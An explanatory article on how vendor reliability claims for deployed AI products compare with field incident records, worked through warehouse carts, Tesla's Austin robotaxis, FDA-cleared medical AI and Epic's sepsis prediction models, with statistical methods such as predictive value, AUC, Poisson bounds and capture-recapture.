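# Vendor reliability claims and field incident records for deployed AI

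## What is a reliability claim, and what is a field record?

A reliability claim is a public statement by a vendor or laboratory about how often its AI product is right or how rarely it causes harm. Companies that sell AI products to hospitals, drivers, police forces and warehouses often publish a figure, such as the share of cancers a product finds or its crashes per million miles. A field record is any evidence of how the product performed in real use. Field records include crash reports, hospital studies, police audits, registries, insurance claims and injury logs.

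Most testing before release takes place in controlled settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that such tests cannot account for the variety of real use, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST defines reliability as correct operation under the conditions of expected use over a given period. It also says an accuracy figure should come with a realistic test set that represents those conditions.

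An incident is an event in which an AI product caused or contributed to harm, or allegedly did, though legal definitions vary. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. The gap is the difference between the claimed value and the field value when both use the same definition. Matching the definitions is hard because a single figure depends on several separate choices.

### The five parts of a claim

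A complete reliability claim specifies five things:

- the event it counts, such as a crash, an injury or a missed tumour
- the exposure, meaning the amount of use against which it counts them (miles driven, patients screened, alerts issued)
- the population of people, sites or machines in the count
- the conditions of use
- the comparator, usually people doing the same task in the same conditions

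Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for driving data in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They add that an evaluator should start with the claim and then work out what evidence it needs, and that the usual mistake is to start with whatever data exist.

In this invented example, a company makes a driverless cart that moves pallets around warehouses. In one year, its carts travel 10 million miles at 25 sites and injure 40 people, or 4 per million miles. Forklifts with human drivers injure 10 people per million miles, so the company advertises "60% fewer injuries". The rows below each change one part of that claim, but not the carts' actual performance, to show how much each part matters.

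| Part changed | New choice | Carts | Forklifts | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Injuries per million miles, all sites and shifts | 4 | 10 | 60% fewer |
| Event | Any contact with a person or shelf | 200 | 100 | Twice as many |
| Exposure | Injuries per million hours | 16 | 80 | 80% fewer |
| Population | The five newest sites left out | 2.2 | 10 | 78% fewer |
| Conditions | Carts on day shifts only, with people in the aisles | 15 | 10 | 50% more |
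| Comparator | Forklifts fitted with a proximity alarm | 4 | 5 | 20% fewer |

The exposure row favors the carts because it counts hours, and the carts travel at 4 miles an hour while the forklifts travel at 8. Miles are probably the fairer measure here, since a slow cart needs twice as many hours to do the same work. The five newest sites account for 1 million of the miles and half of the injuries, and a company could sincerely argue that a site still learning to use the carts should not count. Changing one part of a claim often requires changing another, which the day-shift row (2 million miles, 30 injuries) fails to do. It compares the carts' daytime rate with a forklift rate for all shifts, and forklifts may well injure more people by day too.

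In the event row, the carts look bad because their sensors log every bump while forklift drivers report only the bumps that matter to them. The same thing happens on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared crash reports for highly automated vehicles with the crashes of human drivers. IIHS (2026) had to discard 25% of the unique records it examined because the event happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remainder as milder than anything people typically report to the police, which left about one record in six to compare.

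### Measures for products that raise alerts

Many AI products look for something, such as a disease or a gunshot, and raise an alert. Their vendors usually quote one or more of four measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the product finds. Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. The fourth measure, area under the curve, is explained after an example.

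Suppose a condition affects 1% of 10,000 people, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector finds 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and raises false alarms for 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who don't.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or 15%. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of people who have the condition, is:

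positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence depends on where the detector is used, and it may be very different in the vendor's test set. If half the people in the test set have the condition, 95% of the same detector's alerts are correct. At a prevalence of 10%, only 67% are. This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but in practice they may change too, because the case mix (the blend of easy and hard cases) also changes. Even excellent detectors show this decline. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, an article on the scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, plots it for a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. At a prevalence of 2%, the formula gives that score a positive predictive value of 67%. With specificity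 of 96%, the value falls to 34%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less informative about rare events. The detector in the example gives the right answer for 9,495 of 10,000 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a device that never raised an alert would score 99%.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Area under the curve, or AUC, measures performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at each threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

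Some researchers call AUC misleading for rare conditions because a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree, arguing that AUC measures how well a model ranks people, regardless of prevalence. But they accept that no AUC is high enough to ensure that a model is useful. They illustrate this with ADNEX, a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then recommend against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

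*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a field study from Taiwan, reports all of these measures for a system that marks mouth lesions red when a specialist should see them. Trained non-specialists photographed 602 people with handheld devices during routine screening. The system reached an AUC of 0.957 and an accuracy of 98.5%, figures a vendor could advertise. It raised 68 red flags, of which 12 (17.6%) were right. It found 12 of the 16 lesions that the specialists judged to be high-risk, a sensitivity of 75%. That analysis covered 4,000 judgements, so a system that never raised a red flag would have had an accuracy of 99.6%. The study design may have made the system look somewhat better than it was, because the specialists could see its output while they judged the images and the analysis left out the 11% of images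 that failed a quality check.

A product with a low positive predictive value can still be worth using. Van Calster and colleagues describe 10% as a common threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a malignant one. The detector in the 1% example raises 5.5 false alarms for every true one. That ratio may be acceptable if an alert leads to a second look at a photograph, but too high if it sends armed police to an address.

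### Kinds of field record

The best-known field records are reports that the law requires. Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes that involve either of two kinds of technology. A driver-assistance system (Level 2) steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. A driverless system does all the driving in its operating area without a human driver. NHTSA calls the more automated kind an "automated driving system", a term that covers Levels 3 to 5 on the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and so includes slightly more than driverless vehicles.

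These reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to submit how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the agency does not adjust the counts for fleet size or mileage. A company whose cars transmit data automatically may also report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more of them. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location.

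Medical devices have the same problem on a larger scale. The US Food and Drug Administration receives over two million reports a year of suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. An event reported separately by a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer appears as four records. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates or compare devices, and adds that a report does not establish that the device caused the harm. Some events are also missing from the database. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a count of at least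 12,000.

Public databases of AI incidents depend even more on who happens to notice an incident. Rao and colleagues found that each database applies its own criteria, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage.

| Field record | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident report | That a defined kind of harm occurred, with which product and in what circumstances | How often it occurs per mile or per patient; whether the product caused it |
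| Voluntary report | Unfamiliar failures, and near misses that no rule covers | How common they are; a rise may only reflect publicity |
| Audit | Whether the product was right in a sample of cases, including cases nobody complained about | Performance outside the sample |
| Registry | Outcomes over time for everyone enrolled, with a known total | Cause, if the people who received the product differ from those who did not |
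| Insurance claim | Losses large enough to claim for, set against the number of insured vehicles or sites | Minor harm and near misses; often, whether the AI was in control |
| Injury log | Injuries at a workplace, set against hours worked | Which machine played a part, unless the log has a place for it |
| External validation study | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC on data from places that played no part in building the product | What staff do with the alerts, and whether patients fare better |

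The choice of record also limits which accuracy measures an auditor can compute. An auditor who checks each of a police force's alerts can calculate positive predictive value but not sensitivity, because the events that the detector missed left no alert to check. Finding missed events requires a second source, such as emergency calls, or a specialist who re-examines every image, as in the Taiwanese study.

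### When the record does not match the claim

If a warehouse owner buys the hypothetical carts and sees a different injury rate from the advertised 4 per million miles, the claim may be false, but showing that requires counting the same event over the same miles at the same sites. If the maker counted 40 cart injuries at its 25 sites and the sites' injury logs contain 90 for the same miles, the real rate was 9 per million miles, 5 more than advertised.

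The claim may also be true, but of different conditions from the owner's. An owner who runs the carts only by day, among people on foot, might see 15 injuries per million miles, even though the maker's figure of 4 was correct for a fleet that did four-fifths of its driving at night. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of validity that help sort out such cases. Construct validity concerns whether a figure measures what it is meant to measure, and internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference. External validity, which is limited here, concerns which people and settings a finding extends to.

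California's disengagement reports illustrate a problem with construct validity. Companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads reported how often the automated system handed over to a human driver or the human took over. Ranking the companies by these figures could be unsound even if every figure were accurate. Lin and colleagues point out that the companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and that the state did not design the reports to compare companies.

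Sometimes the field record is too thin to test the maker's claim. Suppose an owner's carts have covered 50,000 miles without hurting anyone. The probability of that clean record is about 82% if the maker's rate of 4 injuries per million miles is right, and still about 61% if the carts are no safer than forklifts. One injury over the same distance would also prove very little, even though it would put the owner's rate at 20 per million miles, five times the advertised figure.

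## How much field data does it take to test a claim?

The amount of data needed depends mostly on how rare the event is. The warehouse owner in the last example had 50,000 miles without an injury, which was too few to distinguish the maker's rate of 4 injuries per million miles from the forklifts' rate of 10. A standard model of rare events shows how many miles would be enough.

### The Poisson model and the rule of three

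The Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives the expected number of events, λ. The probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

At 4 injuries per million miles, the owner should expect 0.2 injuries in 50,000 miles. The formula then gives the 82% chance of a clean record mentioned earlier. It gives only a 2% chance of two or more injuries, so two injuries would be a good reason to doubt the advertised rate.

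For a record with no events (k = 0), the formula reduces to e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, a product would go n miles without an event less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three and 3/n the 95% upper bound. The owner's bound is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 injuries per million miles, which is 15 times the advertised rate. Showing that the rate is below the advertised 4 per million miles would take 750,000 miles without an injury.

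### How many miles without a death?

Road deaths are much rarer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.26 ÷ 100 million), or about 240 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. The requirement grows as human drivers become safer, and the estimated 2025 rate of 1.10 raises it to about 273 million miles.

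*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, works out the equivalent figure for the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It treats each mile as a trial that a car passes with probability R, so the car passes n trials in a row with probability R^n. Setting 1 − R^n to 95% gives 275 million miles, the same answer as the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had logged over 200 million driverless miles by early 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), so the largest fleet can now attempt this test.

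Under the Poisson model, the mileage needed to show that a fleet beats the 2023 rate rises from 238 million miles with no deaths to 377 million after one death and 500 million after two. Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the first 238 million miles without a death. The model also treats each death as independent, but one crash can kill several people, so real counts vary somewhat more than it predicts.

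Measuring the fatality rate takes even more driving. The precision of an estimated rate depends on how many events the fleet has had, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the human rate is fixed and exactly known.

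Claims about more common events are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock take the human rate as 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculate that showing a lower rate would take only 1.6 million crash-free miles, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 65 million miles. But counts of minor crashes depend on what people choose to report, whereas NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, are an example of how much reporting can affect the count.

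### The Austin robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in June 2025, and almost every car had a safety monitor who could intervene. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) estimated the mileage at 800,000, extrapolating from the roughly 700,000 paid miles through November in Tesla's earnings data. That gives one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million.

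A count of 14 crashes could differ substantially from the expected number by chance alone. The exact 95% interval for the expected number is 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. The fleet would have 14 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 7.7, and 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 23.5. Dividing the interval by 0.8 million miles gives 9.6 to 29.4 crashes per million miles.

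Electrek compared the record with two benchmarks for human drivers. Tesla reports that the average US driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or 4.4 per million miles. The other benchmark is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million. Over 800,000 miles, these rates predict 3.5 and 1.6 crashes. Both fall well below the interval, and at the 229,000-mile rate the chance of 14 or more crashes is about 1 in 55,000. Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's benchmark and about eight times as often by the other. Gioino (2026) repeated the comparison in Fortune, in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, and noted that Tesla had not responded to requests for comment.

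The calculation rules out bad luck, but it assumes that the mileage is right and that "crash" is defined the same way for robotaxis and human drivers.

### Does the comparison hold up?

The mileage is uncertain. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, published a few weeks earlier, put the total through November at only 500,000 miles. ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxi troubles grow with seven reported crashes in Austin* estimated 250,000 miles through early November. If the lower figures are right, the crash rate was even higher than 17.5 per million miles. The rate could also be lower, because a count of paid miles may leave out driving between customers, and some of the crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Even so, the interval would include 4.4 per million only if the fleet had driven about 1.75 million miles, more than twice the estimate.

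How an analyst counts the crashes matters more. The table shows the rate recalculated for several versions of the record, for comparison with human rates of 4.4 and 2.

| Version of the record | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrek's estimate | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |
| Lower mileage | 14 | 600,000 | 23.3 | 12.8 to 39.1 |
| Without the four crashes in which the Tesla was stationary | 10 | 800,000 | 12.5 | 6.0 to 23.0 |
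| Without any six crashes | 8 | 800,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 to 19.7 |

So the comparison with Tesla's benchmark stops being statistically clear if six of the 14 crashes don't belong in it. Whether they do depends partly on who was at fault. NHTSA's database includes crashes that other drivers caused, and for months, until May 2026, Tesla withheld the descriptions that would have identified them. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* then acknowledged that the automated system was not to blame for most of the 17 crashes described. They included a city bus that clipped a mirror and a motor scooter that hit a parked robotaxi, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026). But the 229,000-mile benchmark for human drivers also counts collisions that other drivers caused, so anyone who removes these from the robotaxis' total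 should remove them from the human total as well.

Severity is a bigger problem. In 11 of the 14 crashes the robotaxi was moving at 8 miles per hour or less, and in one it backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour. A human driver might not report a bump like that, and the 500,000-mile benchmark covers only crashes reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of total human crashes, including unreported ones, that is twice the reported number, or about one per 262,000 miles. Electrek's rough figure is one per 200,000, which would still leave the robotaxis crashing about 3.5 times as often as human drivers. Both estimates may omit some of the scrapes that robotaxi companies report. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarizes a later Tesla report about a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour.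 The incident counts as a crash with hospitalization because a rider claimed to have sought medical care.

Waymo's record shows that a raw count of reports can make a fleet look worse than human drivers even when it has far fewer injury crashes. EV Powered reports one Waymo accident per 98,000 miles, more than twice the human rate on Tesla's benchmark, but Electrek's February article cites research showing that Waymo has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. As described earlier, IIHS could keep only about one in six of the automated-vehicle records it examined. If the same share of Tesla's 14 crashes were kept, two or three would remain, which could easily differ by chance from the 1.6 expected at the police-reported rate.

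The safety monitors bias the record in Tesla's favor because, as Electrek points out, they may have prevented crashes that the software alone would have had. Nobody outside the company knows how many. Remote staff also drove some of the cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one remote operator who drove a robotaxi up a curb and into a metal fence, and another who hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. The record covers a service run jointly by software and people, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

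The eight-times figure is very weak because it compares every reported bump with police-reported crashes only. The four-times figure uses a better benchmark but still depends on how many minor contacts that benchmark includes. Neither figure supports the idea that the early service was safer than a human driver. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, quotes David Zipper of MIT, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

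### The record through late 2026

Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in late January 2026, but for months the fleet drove very little. Around June, Electrek found only 31 active robotaxis in one week across all cities, 14 of them without a monitor. Tesla had reported 18 crashes in total by then. The latest data contained one new crash, in which another driver hit a stopped Tesla from behind. Electrek attributed the low number of new crashes to the lack of driving.

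On July 22, Tesla's AI chief said that the fleet had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" had covered every minor collision, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the collision rate at 7.9 per million miles, or one per 127,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's figure for human drivers. A fleet that had minor collisions as often as human drivers do would have a 19% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

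The claim depends heavily on the word "notable", because NHTSA's database does list driverless crashes from those months. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors aboard, bringing the total since July 2025 to 43. Motorhead puts the driverless mileage through September at nearly 2 million, so the 24 driverless crashes amount to about 12 per million miles, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.9. This overlaps heavily with the interval for the first 14 crashes, so the data can't show whether removing the monitors changed the rate. The problems of fault and severity apply to these crashes too.

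The fleet's crash rate per mile may well have fallen while its monthly crash count rose, although Motorhead describes the August and September figures as a surge and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. If Tesla's July mileage claim and the later mileage figure are both right, the fleet covered about four-fifths of its driverless miles after the July announcement but had only about 15 of its 24 crashes in August and September. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the dates of the two mileage figures may not line up exactly with the crash reports, but it is a good reason not to judge a growing fleet by its monthly count.

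Two million miles is also less than 1% of the distance needed for a test based on deaths. At the 2023 death rate for human drivers, the expected number of deaths over two million miles is 0.025. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 78% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

The product has also changed. On September 3, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November the agency had recorded eight Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved versions with controls and a human supervisor. Crash rates can't be calculated from these reports without separate mileage for each version. Adding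 the Cybercab crashes to the Model Y's record would increase the sample, but the Poisson model assumes a steady rate, which a new vehicle or a major software update may change. A company that improves its product quickly may never accumulate enough miles on one version to test a claim about it.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

Every calculation so far assumes that the count of events is correct. When a log misses events, comparing it with a second, overlapping log can help estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

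Suppose the maker of a medical device logs 60 harmful events, hospitals log 50, and 20 appear in both logs. The maker caught 20 of the 50 events that the hospitals knew about, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all events, its 60 are 40% of the total, which must be 150. The general formula is:

estimated total = (events in log A × events in log B) ÷ events in both

| | In the hospitals' logs | Not in the hospitals' logs | Total |
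|---|---|---|---|
| In the maker's log | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not in the maker's log | 30 | 60 (estimated) | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The two logs together contain 90 different events, so an estimated 60 were missed by both. This estimate is rough because the overlap of 20 events is partly due to chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 110 to 190 for the total.

The method assumes independence, meaning that an event in one log is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This assumption often fails because serious events tend to reach both logs. Suppose an analyst splits the same events by severity. Among serious events, the maker logged 24, the hospitals logged 20 and 16 appear in both, for an estimated total of 30. Among minor events, the counts are 36, 30 and 4, for an estimated total of 270. The combined estimate is now 300, twice the original.

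Hospitals that forward their reports to the maker cause the same kind of error. If 10 of the 20 shared events reached the maker only because a hospital forwarded them, the maker found 50 events by itself, 10 of which the hospitals also had. The estimate becomes 50 × 50 ÷ 10, or 250. The opposite error can occur when nurses who have already called the maker don't fill in the hospital's form, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. Poor record matching has the same effect. An analyst who fails to match 5 of the 20 shared events would estimate 200 events instead of the correct 150.

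Comparing two logs can't reveal a kind of event that neither log could contain. If an AI product misses a tumour and nobody finds out, neither the maker nor the hospital has anything to record. An analyst of human driving might compare police reports with insurance claims, but a driver who scrapes a pole and pays cash for the repair appears in neither.

Under-reporting also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If only 40% of events are logged, the upper bound on the event rate after n miles with no logged event is 3/(0.4n), or 7.5/n. The warehouse owner would then need about 1.9 million miles without a logged injury, up from 750,000, to show that the carts injure fewer than 4 people per million miles.

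## Does medical AI perform in hospitals as its makers report?

Hospitals that want to check a maker's figures can start with the summary the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale in the US. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker must show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker doesn't always need independent clinical evidence, and the older product may never have had a rigorous clinical test.

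### What makers disclose before sale

Researchers read the public summaries for all 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, and recorded which facts each summary included. The FDA cleared 668 of the devices (97%) through its 510(k) pathway.

| Fact in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) |
| Number of participants | 323 (47%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) |
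| Specificity | 152 (22%) |
| Positive predictive value | 43 (6%) |
| AUC | 43 (6%) |
| Participants' demographics | 31 (4%) |
| Results of a randomized trial | 6 (1%) |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 (under 1%) |

Among summaries that gave the number of participants, the median was 300, which is a small sample for measuring sensitivity. If 30 of the 300 have a disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%.

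The table may make the evidence look thinner than it is. Some of the devices are whole scanners with AI components, for which sensitivity may not apply. Makers may also have results that their public summaries leave out, though hospitals can't check results they haven't seen. The number of cleared devices has since roughly doubled to 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and 78% are for radiology. Hospitals often learn how well a product works only when someone tests it on real patients after it goes on sale.

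### Epic's original sepsis model

The best-known test of this kind involved software that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score from each patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

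In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Across 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that only 12% of the alerts were correct.

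Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also objected to the low threshold, which it considered suitable for a rapid response team but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. The low threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases.

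Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is 7% of the 2,552 cases, and the researchers cited that percentage as evidence that the model added little to what clinicians already knew. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

Epic and the researchers also measured different things. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepts that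 Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but calls billing codes an imprecise way to identify sepsis. Because the definitions differ, 0.63 and Epic's range aren't strictly comparable.

Later studies suggest that much of the gap depends on how sepsis is defined and which predictions are counted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a 2024 study by another University of Michigan team. The model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when it counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis,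 and 53% when it counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 study, suspects that the model was picking up signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had started treatment. Epic's AUC may well have been correct under its own definition of sepsis, but that definition dates sepsis to the clinician's response, so it is a poor test of the early warning hospitals wanted.

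Epic also defended the model by pointing to its effect on patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* quotes a spokesperson who credited it with helping to save thousands of lives and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. The study linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after an alert based on the model was introduced.

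Dutta and colleagues consider the Cull result prone to bias because it compares patients before and after the alert and relies on billing codes. New alerts can lead staff to recognize milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alerts save no lives. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die and the hospital then diagnoses another 50 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13%.

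### Epic's revised model

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that a hospital system can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the revised model across three sites, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which cites a video call with Epic staff. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88.

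Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using data from just after each system switched to it. Dutta and colleagues ran it at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in silent mode, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also tested it silently, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, but without training it on local patients.

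| Model and place | Epic's AUC | Measured AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan Medicine, 2018–19 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Original, four health systems | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Revised, same four health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham | 0.84–0.88 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Revised, Tufts Medicine | 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

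The alert figures in the first row are for a threshold that caught 33% of cases. Those in the other rows are for thresholds that caught about 60%.

At almost every site, the revised model matched or exceeded the AUC that Epic reported. It also did better than the original at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same patients. That comparison is the best evidence of improvement, because AUC depends heavily on who is in the sample and how the researchers define sepsis. The original model's AUC was 0.63 in the 2021 study and as high as 0.84 in the newer one, even though its formula had not changed.

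Case mix accounts for some of this variation. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were to the emergency department and ended without admission. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia, so including such visits raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the revised model's AUC was only 0.75.

Results still also depended on how sepsis was defined. The AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham used Sepsis-3, the research definition on which Epic's model is trained. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally. Although the quality-reporting definition gave the highest AUC, 6.8% of alerts at one threshold were correct under it, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, which counts more than twice as many cases.

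Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the revised model's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases there would have given a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases. But many of the excluded patients probably had sepsis when they arrived, so no early-warning system could have helped them much.

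Staff who receive the alerts may also find the model less accurate than they would expect from its AUC. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but the AUCs in the table count each hospital stay once, usually by its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

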